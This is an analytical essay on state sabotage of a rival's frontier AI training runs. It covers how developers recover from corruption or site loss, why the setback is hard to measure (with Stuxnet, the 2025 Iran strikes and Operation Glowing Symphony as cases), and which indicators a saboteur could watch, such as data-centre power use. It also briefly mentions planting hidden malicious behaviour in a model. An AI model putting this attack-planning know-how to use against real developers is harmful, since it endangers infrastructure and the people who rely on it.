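Some corruption does little harm. Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), a study of how such errors spread, the effect of a wrong value may disappear in later steps or persist. If it persists, the model's errors may suddenly jump later, the model may stop improving, or the finished model may be worse without any earlier sign of a problem. In the example, if engineers found that the fault had done no lasting damage, they could keep all 20 days of work and would lose at most the five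 days of diagnosis. They could lose less time by letting the run continue while they investigated.

Silent corruption is an ordinary problem for large runs. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it expected silent corruption to affect Gemini 1.0 every week or two. Meta's run on 32,000 chips had 37 interruptions from silent corruption and related numerical errors, which engineers traced to seven machines. Finding the causes took between several hours and several days. In one case, the fault had affected 32 of the model's two trillion parameters.

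Developers are getting faster at catching silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error. In earlier training runs, Google could take many hours to find the machine responsible, and then had to repeat many steps. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the answers. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault. Google could then identify a faulty chip within a few minutes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) likewise found that repeating the latest step could effectively limit the harm if the software detected the corruption immediately. The tests used models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

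Corruption that a developer catches within minutes sets a run back about as much as a crash does. The 20-day delay in the example is an assumption, and no published record shows how common such a long delay would be. All the cases above involved faulty hardware, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a developer would find a deliberate fault. The same altered parameters could set the target back by anything from a few minutes to several weeks, depending on when the developer discovers the change, and the saboteur may never learn that date.

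### Moving the run to another site

If the damaged site will take months to repair, the developer can try to continue training somewhere else. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney cite this option, and the developer's ability to eventually rebuild what it lost, as reasons to doubt that sabotage would work at all. Moving is possible, but the developer needs a copy of the checkpoint, enough chips, and software that can use them. Training can't resume until all three are ready, so the recovery time depends on whichever takes longest.

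Copying the checkpoint is usually the easy part. Checkpoints for large models often run to several terabytes. Sending 10 terabytes to another data centre takes between four and a half and eleven hours at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A developer that routinely keeps copies elsewhere can skip this step. The new site also needs the training data. Beam's main run used 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take up about 95 terabytes at four bytes per token. That could take several days to send, but training can begin as soon as the first part arrives.

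The new site will rarely have the same number of chips as the old one. This mismatch used to be a nuisance because developers split a model to fit a particular arrangement of machines, but newer software handles it better. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the systems that keep one kind of post-training running, describes checkpoints that a developer can reload on a cluster of a different size. The checkpoints also record how much of the data the run has used, so that it doesn't repeat or skip any.

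Chips are a more serious limit. Developers keep spares for ordinary failures, but far too few to replace a lost data centre. A supercomputer built from 9,216 of Google's Ironwood chips can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each while keeping 1,024 in reserve. That reserve is generous for replacing broken machines, but it is only an eighth of what the four jobs use, and it is in the same place as the chips it is meant to replace.

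A developer with no idle site would have to take chips from other work, such as serving customers or testing ideas for the next model. Its speed would depend on what it was willing to give up. A company might hesitate to cut off paying customers to save two weeks, but a government that considered the project vital might order it to do so the same day.

No one appears to have published a count of the sites that could take over a frontier training run. Even an accurate count would overstate the target's options, because the target can use only sites that it owns or can rent, and many of those will be busy. Published reports show that some developers have more than one site. Google has trained its largest models across multiple data centres since Gemini 1.0. Meta's cluster of 100,000 chips fills several neighbouring buildings, but these offer less protection than distant sites would because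 they may share a power supply and other services.

A developer can reduce the delay by training at a smaller site until its main data centre reopens. Suppose a run has 30 days left when an attack closes the data centre for 20 days, and the developer can find a quarter as many chips elsewhere. Training there for those 20 days would complete five days' worth of work, so the run would lose 15 days instead of 20. The developer should then move back, because doing all the remaining work at the smaller site would take 120 days, compared with 50 if it had simply waited. If the second site had three quarters as many chips, the run would lose only five days. These figures ignore moving time, which might be a day or two each way and would cancel much of the benefit from a very small site.

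### Training at several sites at once

A developer that already trains at several sites doesn't have to move anything. If it loses one of four equal sites, it can in principle continue at three quarters of its speed, so a ten-day outage delays the run by two and a half days.

Training across several sites is difficult because, in the usual method, the chips have to combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's alternative, which divides the chips into groups that train on their own for longer before exchanging results. In a simulation with eight data centres, this reduced the necessary bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Google DeepMind also trained a real model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links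 between data centres can provide.

Google DeepMind's engineers tested the system by deliberately causing failures. Training continued after they removed entire groups of chips, and the groups rejoined once the chips were available again. This test matters more to a saboteur than most of the records above because it resembles the loss of a whole site rather than a single machine.

Dividing the chips into more groups makes a run harder to stop. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper on the system, simulates a run on 1.2 million chips, each of which fails once a year on average, so that one fails about every 26 seconds. Goodput was 70 percent with two groups and 93 percent with sixteen. With twice as many chips, the figures were 54 and 86 percent. The models did about as well on tests as those from runs without failures.

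Other methods avoid waiting for a slow or missing site. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes one that combines the results once, for example, 90 percent of the groups have reported. Late results can go into the next round.

It is less certain that a developer could train a frontier model this way. The model that Google DeepMind trained across four regions had 12 billion parameters, and the one in the failure simulation had 2 billion. Beam, which is not the largest current model, has 501 billion. Methods that work on small models often work on larger ones, but a developer would take a considerable risk by switching to an unfamiliar method in the middle of its most expensive run. A run that used several sites from the beginning is much more likely to survive the loss of one than a run that has to spread to other sites in an emergency.

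Extra sites also offer less protection against corruption than against outages. Wan and colleagues warn that one faulty machine can spread its errors to every other machine when they combine their results. The same may happen between data centres training one model together. An outage at one site would leave the others working, but if one site had sent out bad results for a week, all of them might have to go back to an older checkpoint.

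*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* links the potential for sabotage to frontier training's current need for many thousands of advanced chips, and warns that this need could change. If training used the same number of chips but spread them across distant sites, the target would still be large, but a saboteur would have to estimate how much each site contributed before it could judge how much losing one had set the run back.

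### The later stages of training

Post-training has usually been a smaller job than the main run, so it is easier to move. For Llama 3, Meta planned a main run of up to 1.2 million steps, then fine-tuned its largest models on examples of good answers for about 9,000 steps at a time, over six rounds. The comparison is rough because the steps differ in size, but post-training was clearly the smaller job. By then the developer also has a finished base model, and if it has stored a copy safely, an attack on post-training can't destroy the work of the main run.

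The work left after the main run is growing as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Reflection used 10,500 chips for four weeks on this stage, longer than Beam's main run had taken. Only another large site could have taken over that job without a long delay, so a saboteur's analysts can no longer assume that only small jobs remain after the main run.

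Reinforcement learning is easier to divide up, however. Some machines generate the model's attempts at the tasks, while others use the results to update its parameters. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes a system in which the machines generating attempts can keep working while those updating the parameters recover from a failure. If a machine generating attempts fails, the system replaces it, and training continues on the others. The machines that update the parameters are harder to replace because they need a checkpoint and a record of which data they have already used.

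## Setback: delay compared with what would have happened anyway

Setback is how much later the rival reaches a given AI capability than it would have without the attack. The saboteur may eventually learn when the rival reached it, but nobody can observe when that would have happened otherwise. Even the rival's own managers had only a schedule, which they might have missed without any attack.

Damage and recuperation time are easier to establish than setback. An inspector with free access to the data centre could count the broken machines and check the logs to see when training resumed, but would still have to estimate the setback by working out what the company would have done with the lost time.

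The length of the setback also depends on which capability level the analyst picks. A company might abandon a spoiled model and go straight to the next one. It could then reach the first model's intended level four months late and the second model's on time, so the setback would be four months if measured at the first level and zero at the second.

Few writers on sabotage say how much delay would count as success. Delaney does in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the arguments over MAIM. For simplicity, he treats China as the saboteur and the United States as the target, and says China has carried out its threat only if its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. He thinks this is about 60 percent likely if China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.

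The attacks he has in mind range from cyber operations to nuclear strikes, so six months is a standard for a whole campaign and would be hard for a single intrusion to meet. A nine-hour stoppage would fall far short. So would the 25 days a developer might lose to a fault it found late, unless they led to further delays in the rest of the programme.

### Lost work and lost time

A delay to a training run often sets the programme back by less than the full delay. Suppose a run is due to finish on 1 March, but the team that will test the model is busy until 20 March, so the run has 19 days of slack. An attack that delays the run by 15 days causes no setback to the programme, and one that delays it by 25 days causes a setback of six days.

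Extra chips can also make up lost time, but the setback depends on whether the company would have added them anyway. If an attack destroys 20 days of finished work when a run has 60 days left, the company has 80 days of work to do. With a quarter more chips, it trains a quarter faster and finishes in 64 days. If the company added the chips because of the attack, the setback is four days. If they were due to arrive anyway, the original 60 days of work would have taken 48, so the setback is 16 days. To calculate the setback, an outsider who saw the chips arrive would need to know why the company had ordered them.

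A saboteur worried about a rival state has to consider that state's other companies too. If one company would have reached a dangerous capability in June and another in July, delaying the first by a year sets the state back by only a month. The second company may also speed up if it can hire the first one's idle engineers or rent its chips.

Developers also learn from the lost run which settings worked and where the training went wrong, and they may have better data by the time they start again. The repeated run can produce a stronger model than the original would have.

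Other effects can make the setback larger than the lost work. Delaney points out that China might be able to plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model, or might falsely claim to have done so. Either could stop the United States from trusting its models for sensitive uses, such as military ones. A false claim would leave every machine and file intact, so an analyst following the doctrine would grade the damage as NO EFFECT. But the claim could still keep a finished model out of service for months. Whether that delay counts as setback depends on whether the saboteur's leaders wanted to delay the capability itself or its use.

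New security rules can also delay the programme. If they slow all of a company's research by 5 percent, the programme falls behind by about two and a half weeks for every year they stay in force. This could easily exceed the time lost directly to a short stoppage, though the rules would also make the next attack harder.

### The final run's share of research

Losing the final training run probably does not mean losing most of the project, judging by OpenAI's spending on computing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and computing, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this, or roughly 10 percent, went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

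The split depends on which runs count as final. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced the released version, so the trial runs before it fall into the other 90 percent. Epoch AI based the split on press reports of OpenAI's total spending and on its own estimates of what each model cost to train. The result covers one company in one year, and the split could be quite different at a smaller developer or in 2026.

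At 2024 rates, $500 million bought about five weeks of OpenAI's research computing. If the company had lost every final training run of that year, it could in theory have repeated them all in five weeks by using all its research chips. The work would have taken longer in practice, because a run can't make good use of unlimited chips and its steps have to happen in order. OpenAI would also have had to suspend other experiments, which would have shifted part of the delay to later models.

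However, most of what the company had paid for would have survived, because the experiments had taught it how to train the model. Epoch AI notes that a competitor that learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The target of an attack is better placed to do this than any competitor, since it already has the training recipe.

Repeating a run also takes up a smaller share of a company's computing budget as that budget grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is increasing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. At Anthropic's rate, spending doubles every six months, so a run that would take up a fifth of the computing budget today would take up a tenth half a year later, if prices stayed the same.

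Losing a final run could still cause a substantial delay. A run that accounts for a tenth of the spending can take up a much larger share of the schedule if everybody is waiting for it to finish. But if the project had taken a year, an analyst who concluded from this that the rival had lost a year's work would almost certainly be wrong.

### Stuxnet

The sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is the best-documented attempt to set back a secretive programme by cyberattack. The plant used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that Iran linked in groups of 164 called cascades. Stuxnet, the malware used in the attack, changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors and hid the change from the operators. Experts' estimates of the setback range from nothing to five years, although most of them used the same data.

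The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, published those data as quarterly counts of Iran's centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from these counts that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010. The number installed had peaked at 8,692. Iran's centrifuges broke often, and officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could fail in a year. At that rate, Iran should have lost a little over 200 in three months.

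Most of the trouble was in one section of the plant, module A26, which had 18 cascades. Twelve of them were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and only six in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, and six were still enriching. The machines disconnected that winter had therefore mostly been idle, without uranium in them, so losing them reduced current output only a little. The earlier fall from 12 enriching cascades to six did reduce the plant's working capacity. Albright and colleagues thought a problem had probably caused that fall, but could not say whether it was Stuxnet.

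The loss of about 1,000 centrifuges can be described as a ninth of those installed or a fifth of the roughly 4,900 that were enriching uranium at the peak in mid-2009. The Cato Institute and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ both use the larger fraction, but the Cato Institute puts the delay at months, while RTÉ was still calling the cumulative effect on Iran's nuclear ambitions devastating in June 2025.

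Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose. Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, used the IAEA's figures to calculate that Iran produced 52 to 57 kilograms a month through October 2009, about 80 from late November to the following August, and 91 in the autumn of 2010. Output rose even though Iran was running fewer cascades (23 or 24 for most of 2010, compared with 30 in May 2009), because each centrifuge was producing about 75 percent more.

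Jones concluded that the cyberattack had not slowed Iran at all. He calculated that even if output had fallen in line with the number of cascades, by 20 to 23 percent over 18 months, Iran would have lost about four months of production. He thought this fully refuted claims by U.S. and Israeli officials that Iran was three to five years from a weapon.

Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, also found the evidence of serious harm circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the plant's performance had improved every year, including during the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she allowed that growth might have been faster without the attack, but said "it is evident that there was no setback during that period".

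On the definition used here, Barzashka's second statement doesn't follow from the first. She showed that output did not decline, but Iran still suffered a setback if output would have grown faster without the attack. According to Ynetnews, she also cited the growing number of working machines after August 2010 as evidence that the worm had not made it harder for Iran to install more. But the number would also have grown if Iran had been recovering from damage.

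Albright and colleagues used a higher standard, the output the centrifuges were designed to achieve. They noted that actual output was rising but still far below that level, so Iran may have missed its own target. Between February and August 2010, the plant also used more uranium for each kilogram it produced, which could mean that the centrifuges were working inefficiently. A follow-up report from Albright's institute in February 2011, quoted in Dawn, said the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

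In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay drew on the IAEA's reports and the institute's analyses and judged that, at best, Stuxnet had temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment. His baseline was therefore the rate Iran would have reached without interference. In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters published in 2014, he argued that the attackers had limited their ambitions by designing the software to reduce efficiency and avoid a catastrophic breakdown, because the operation could accomplish nothing without secrecy.

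### One set of figures, several baselines

By Jones's figures, Iran produced roughly 80 kilograms of uranium a month from about 24 cascades between 22 November 2009 and 6 August 2010, a period of about eight and a half months. The setback is how much sooner Iran would have had the same amount without the attack, so it depends on the production rate we assume for that case. At 100 kilograms a month, for example, Iran would have needed only 80 percent of the time, so the setback would be 20 percent of eight and a half months, or about 1.7 months.

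| What Iran would have done without the attack | Output per month | Setback by August 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued at the rate of autumn 2009 | 57 kg | None |
| Run 30 cascades as productively as it ran 24 | 100 kg | 1.7 months |
| Run every installed centrifuge, or 53 cascades, as productively | 177 kg | 4.6 months |

The first baseline is close to the one Jones and Barzashka used. It is too low if Iran's engineers would have improved the machines anyway. The last baseline is surely too high, since Iran had never run nearly that many machines at once. The middle one is the most plausible, but it assumes that the gain in output per machine had nothing to do with the attack. The Cato Institute suggests that the attack spurred Iran to produce more than it otherwise would have. If so, the setback may have been zero or even negative.

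None of these baselines could give a setback of years, because a programme can't fall more than eight and a half months behind in eight and a half months. Anyone who claimed a longer delay at that point was forecasting that Iran would fall further behind, for example because it would run out of parts or have to rebuild the plant. Kaspersky Lab, a computer security company, suggested five years or more. Internal estimates from the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, according to a New York Times report that emptywheel quotes. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because enrichment had steadily recovered. The official estimate was also about Iran's progress towards being able to build nuclear weapons, which depends on more than the output of one plant.

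Jones thought that the large estimates survived because people liked them. He borrowed the idea from the intelligence analyst Roberta Wohlstetter, who had written about how British analysts in the 1930s assessed the German battleship Bismarck. The ship's dimensions suggested that Germany was breaking a treaty limit on weight, but the analysts decided that it must have an unusually shallow draught, an explanation the Germans had never offered. A government that has ordered a risky act of sabotage has a similar reason to believe a large estimate of the setback, and the baseline is the easiest part of the calculation to adjust unnoticed.

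Barzashka argued that Iran could carry on quietly while the world mistakenly believed its programme had suffered badly, and that it also became more careful about protecting its sites. She concluded that Stuxnet was of net benefit to Iran if its government wanted a bomb. The production figures do not support so strong a conclusion, but her argument is a fair warning about acting on an overestimate of the damage.

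It isn't even clear which events an analyst should leave out when estimating what would have happened anyway. Iran's enemies also sabotaged power units that Iran had bought in Turkey, and more than one version of Stuxnet was in circulation. Lindsay (2025), in *Age of deception*, devotes a chapter to reinterpreting Stuxnet as secret diplomacy, and the Hertie School's announcement of a later talk by Lindsay describes it as one part of campaigns that lasted two decades. A single version of Stuxnet could have caused a delay of a few weeks while the whole effort caused a much longer one. A saboteur that attacked an AI company repeatedly would have the same trouble attributing the delay to individual attacks.

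### What the inspectors could and couldn't count

Without the IAEA's reports, outsiders would have had little to argue about except officials' statements. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and Ali Akbar Salehi, then its nuclear chief, claimed that Iran had stopped the virus before it did harm. Using the inspectors' counts, Albright and colleagues could show that the disruption was considerably worse than either man had said, and Jones could show that claims that the plant had been crippled were also wrong.

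The inspectors recorded what Iran had but not the reasons for it. They didn't know what type of equipment controlled the speed of the centrifuge motors, and Iran had never let them examine the control systems closely. When Iran briefly stopped enriching uranium in November 2010, it offered no explanation. It may have been repairing damage or removing the malware.

Quarterly counts also miss what happens between them. A centrifuge that broke in December and was replaced by January would not show up as missing. Israel National News reported that, according to a Western diplomat with access to the IAEA's confidential reports, Iran had replaced broken machines quickly and seemed to be working hard to keep output steady. Albright and colleagues thought that such repairs might have hidden damage in module A24, which looked healthy. The harder Iran worked to keep output steady, the less anyone could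 learn from the output figures about the damage, or about how far that effort had set back the rest of the programme.

Better counts would have narrowed the range of estimates, but they could not have shown what would have happened without the attack. AI companies have no equivalent of the IAEA's quarterly reports, so a saboteur would face the same disagreement over the baseline without the counts that limited it.

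### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Unlike Stuxnet, these attacks left craters visible in commercial satellite images, but estimates of the setback still differed greatly.

Within days, reporters learned of a preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that put the delay at a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said that several key sites would take years to rebuild. In early July, the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years. IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

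Some of these statements were compatible because the speakers meant different milestones. Iran could get a few cascades running long before it had rebuilt its underground plants. If it had saved enough of its enriched uranium, it might also be able to build a weapon without the old plants. Each milestone would be delayed by a different amount, so an estimate that doesn't name the milestone is nearly useless.

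It was also unclear what Iran would have done without the strikes. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. If Iran would never have built one, the strikes could not have delayed it. They might even have persuaded Iran's leaders to start, which would have brought a weapon closer regardless of how many centrifuges the strikes destroyed.

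The evidence soon got worse. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the last inspectors left the country within days. Just before the strikes, the agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had been unable to check this stock for five months.

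Analysts were in a much better position to estimate Iran's setback in 2010 than in 2025. In 2010, they had hardly any visible damage to look at, but they learned every few months how much uranium Iran was making, which showed what it could still do. In 2025, they no longer had those figures, only photographs of what Iran had lost. Bombing a data centre might leave a saboteur in the 2025 position, with an excellent picture of the ruined building but no idea where the company was now training its models.

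### Measuring setback from release dates

A saboteur without inspectors might estimate the delay from the public release dates of AI companies' models. If a company usually releases a major model every six months and the first one after the attack takes eight, the attack may have set the company back two months.

The gaps vary even without sabotage. If they are normally distributed with an average of six months and a standard deviation of two, about a third will be more than two months longer or shorter than average.

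The analyst therefore needs a threshold above which a gap counts as suspicious. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of normal gaps, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which is 6 + 1.645 × 2, or about 9.3 months. An attack that causes a two-month delay raises the expected gap to eight months. The actual gap will exceed 9.3 months only about 26 percent of the time, so the analyst will miss the delay in roughly three cases out of four.

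The chance of detecting a delay rises with its length, reaching 80 percent at about five months and about 91 percent at six months, which is Delaney's threshold. On these assumptions, release dates are a reasonable test of whether a campaign met that threshold, but they are unreliable for detecting much shorter delays.

They are also slow. If the attack comes three months after the last release, the analyst has to wait more than six months before the gap can pass the threshold. A rival could complete its breakout to a dangerous capability in that time.

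Random variation would average out over more gaps. Detecting a two-month delay four times out of five would take about seven gaps, each lengthened by two months. Since each attack lengthens only one gap, a saboteur would have to attack seven times over more than four years, and the target would presumably change its defences and schedule along the way.

The calculation overstates the chance of detecting a delay because it treats the average and the standard deviation as known. The analyst has to estimate them from the company's past releases. With only five earlier gaps between releases, the chance of detecting a two-month delay falls to just under one in five.

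Comparing the target with a company that nobody attacked helps account for delays that affect both, such as those from a chip shortage, but it also adds the other company's own random delays. If both companies' gaps vary equally, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only when the correlation between them is greater than 0.5. An average over several companies would work better, provided that none of them changed its plans after hearing that a competitor was in trouble.

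A company chooses when to release a model. It can hold back a finished model for testing or release a weaker one early, so even a perfectly measured delay in release may not be a delay in capability.

### A baseline that moves

All these calculations use a fixed normal pace for the rival, but at some companies that pace is changing quickly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, studied internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

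METR measured improvement on tasks, which need not translate into more frequent releases. But suppose a rival began progressing twice as fast, and the normal gap between its model releases shrank from six months to three. An attack that caused a two-month delay would lengthen the gap to five months. An analyst who still expected six would see the model come out a month early and report that the attack had failed. Barzashka's argument about Iran has the same weakness, since a programme that is speeding up can suffer a real delay and still outperform its past results.

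The analyst could try to forecast the faster pace, but would first have to know about it. METR had access to Anthropic's data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. A foreign saboteur reading the published version would know that the baseline had moved but would have trouble checking by how much.

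Faster progress also makes a delay of a given length more damaging. If progress is twice as fast, a company that loses two months misses as much improvement as it would have missed in four months before. If a saboteur's leaders chose a six-month threshold based on how much progress a rival used to make in that time, a three-month setback would now be enough.

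## What the saboteur can observe after the attack

A saboteur that can't inspect the data centre has to rely on indicators, which are observable signs of whether the attack worked. Examples include a server that stops responding, an order for replacement chips, or an engineer who suddenly cancels a holiday.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of an attack on a power station. Analysts might look for lights that don't work or heavier use of backup generators. They can check whether a headquarters that depends on the station still has electricity and read the local news for reports of a power cut. They can also look for repair crews, the only one of these signs found at the station itself.

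Indicators are harder to use when they are scattered, build up slowly or soon disappear, and those from a training run can do all three. The signs may be spread across a data centre, an office and a supplier's order book. A fault may take weeks to affect the model, while a nine-hour stoppage leaves nothing to see the following week.

When planners choose their indicators before the attack, they also have to decide which kinds of intelligence could detect them, and they need a baseline. Suppose a data centre's electricity use falls by a third on the night of an attack. The drop means little if similar drops happen on many other nights. An analyst can learn this only from months of earlier readings, so collection has to start months before the attack.

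The saboteur can calculate most measures of performance from its own records, since its operators know which machines they reached and when. Measures of effectiveness require information about the rival. An American operation against the Islamic State shows that this information is much harder to get, even for an attacker with excellent intelligence.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

In late 2016, the U.S. government authorised Operation Glowing Symphony, a campaign to deny the Islamic State the use of the internet. U.S. Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, ran the campaign, which focused on the group's propaganda. The National Security Archive (2018), a nongovernmental organisation that publishes declassified records, obtained many of the internal documents. Censors removed much of the text, but enough remains to show how the attackers judged their own work.

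Staff at U.S. Cyber Command split the assessment in two. One part covered how well the forces carried out the plan, and the staff expected nearly all the information for it to come from their own mission reports. The other part covered whether the operation had its intended effects, which a briefer called "a significantly more difficult task". For each intended effect, the staff chose one or two measures of effectiveness. They listed indicators under each measure, ranked by how likely the staff were to get the data and how informative the data would be.

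Two weeks after presenting this scheme, the briefer reported that the execution had succeeded. Every indicator the staff had evaluated was green except one, which was amber. The briefer didn't cover effectiveness because the staff were still waiting for data and intelligence, and U.S. Cyber Command left it out of another briefing for the same reason. The commanders therefore knew the operation had gone to plan well before they knew whether it had hurt the enemy.

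The operators behind Operation GLOWING had better access than most attackers could hope for. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING*, every U.S. intelligence agency knew the plan in advance and had positioned its collection to gauge the impact. The operators also captured data from the group they attacked and had to seek extra help to work through it.

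After 30 days, U.S. Cyber Command concluded that it had made the Islamic State lose time and resources, and the intelligence agencies judged that it had disrupted the group's media. But the command found the full impact hard to assess. Part of the explanation is missing from the released text, but it seems that something else was serving similar functions for the group. If so, the attackers had the same problem as the analysts in the generator example, who could see that one machine was gone but not what the backups were doing.

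A second report, U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING*, drew on more evidence. Signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) suggested disruption inside the group's media organisation. By then, the operators also had permission to collect information on how the group produced and distributed its material. Even so, there were signs that distribution continued.

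The Washington Times (2020) reported that both assessments found the operation had "successfully contested ISIL in the information domain" (ISIL is another name for the group). This is a low standard, because a saboteur could truthfully claim to have contested a rival's training run without delaying it by a day. Leaders who wanted a six-month delay would learn almost nothing from such a finding.

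Working from outside the government, the National Security Archive compared the documents with George Washington University research that showed a sizeable drop in the group's social media activity. On that basis, it made a partial and preliminary judgment that the operation had worked. The drop is suggestive, but Cyber Command had coordinated the operation with a military offensive in Mosul, and the group may have posted less simply because it was losing the city.

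One of the command's lessons was to base measures of effectiveness on what intelligence agencies know, or are likely to know, about the enemy. This is sensible because a measure is useless if nobody can collect the data, but it could tempt analysts to measure whatever is easiest to see. In AI sabotage, that would probably be a data centre's electricity use, even though the leaders want to know when the rival will have a working model.

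The Islamic State was also easier to observe than an AI company would be. Propaganda has to reach the public to be useful, so the attackers could check for new releases every day. An AI developer can keep a partly trained model private for months.

### Losing access

Access to the company's network could help an intruder judge the damage, but the attack may destroy the intruder's connection or alert the company to it.

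A 2009 report on cyberattack by the U.S. National Academies described this difficulty. An attacker can send a message to a machine and see whether it replies. If it doesn't, the attack may have disabled it. But the operators may have configured the machine to ignore such messages, or they may have noticed a failed attack and switched the machine off themselves. In that case, they can switch it back on at any time.

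The saboteur could install sensors in advance to report the damage. The National Academies thought this could reduce the uncertainty in some situations. However, a sensor inside the target can report only while its machine is working and it has a way to send data. If the sensor stops reporting, the saboteur still has to work out whether the attack disabled the machine, the engineers disconnected it, or somebody found the sensor.

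The company's repairs can make the damage even harder to observe. Engineers who suspect an intruder may isolate the affected machines and reinstall their software. The National Academies point out that administrators will use what they learn from the first attack to close off routes for another, so keeping a system down is likely to be much harder than bringing it down. The same work could shut out an intruder who only wanted to watch. The saboteur may therefore see the run stop but lose access just as the engineers begin to restart it, when the saboteur most needs to see what is happening.

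The saboteur could keep some of its access out of the attack and use it only to observe. But a company investigating the attack may well find that access, and the saboteur would then lose a source that might have been useful for years.

Before a cyberattack in Glowing Symphony, U.S. planners had to submit an assessment of what intelligence the attack would gain and lose, along with a legal review and other documents. CyberScoop reports that Cyber Command frequently clashed with the intelligence agencies during the operation, though not necessarily over this trade-off. The trade-off would be harder for a government deciding whether to sabotage an AI project, because the spies who warned it about the project may be the only people who could tell it whether the attack had worked.

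Secrecy removes another source of evidence. In a chapter of *The Virtual Battlefield*, Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation discusses "sub rosa" cyber war, in which neither side publicly acknowledges its victories and defeats, or even that a conflict exists. He argues that such a war is possible partly because damage is hard to assess. Secrecy also makes the damage harder to assess, because if the saboteur wants to stay hidden and the target doesn't want to look vulnerable, nobody will publish the kind of account that Viasat gave after the attack on its modems.

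In 2009, the National Academies called the methods for assessing cyber damage "still primitive" compared with those for bombs and missiles, and suggested that the resulting uncertainty might discourage attackers from relying on cyberattack for important missions. The tools have surely improved since then, but they still don't show an attacker why a machine has stopped responding.

### Other sources

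A saboteur that loses its network access can still learn about the damage in other ways, which differ in what they reveal and how long they take. The times below are rough and assume that the saboteur set up its intelligence collection before the attack.

| Source | Level of damage it bears on | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining network access | Change to the machines, and sometimes loss of function | Minutes to hours | Other sites, and anything after the company removes the intruder |
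| Intercepted communications | Loss of function, and sometimes damage to the programme | Hours to weeks | Private conversations and messages the saboteur can't read |
| Satellite images and power data | Physical damage, and whether the chips are running | Hours to weeks | What the chips are computing |
| Human sources | Loss of function and damage to the programme | Days to months | Anything the source doesn't know or misunderstands |
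| Purchases and hiring | Damage to the programme | Weeks to months | Repairs with spare parts, and the reason for an order |
| Published models | Damage to the programme | Months | When the developer reached the capability, and why it was late |

Electricity is the most promising of these for a quick answer because large data centres use so much of it. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest site operating in September 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, about as much as a nuclear reactor generates. Outsiders can also study some sites in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

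These figures describe a site's maximum capacity. To assess an attack, the saboteur needs to track the site's current activity through repeated readings of power or heat.

A sudden stop can show up clearly in such readings. In its paper on Llama 3, Meta reported that power use across the data centre could rise or fall suddenly by tens of megawatts when thousands of chips started or stopped work together. But ordinary pauses, such as waiting to save a checkpoint, had the same effect. Some sites use batteries to smooth out these swings and protect the electricity grid, which also makes the run harder to follow from outside.

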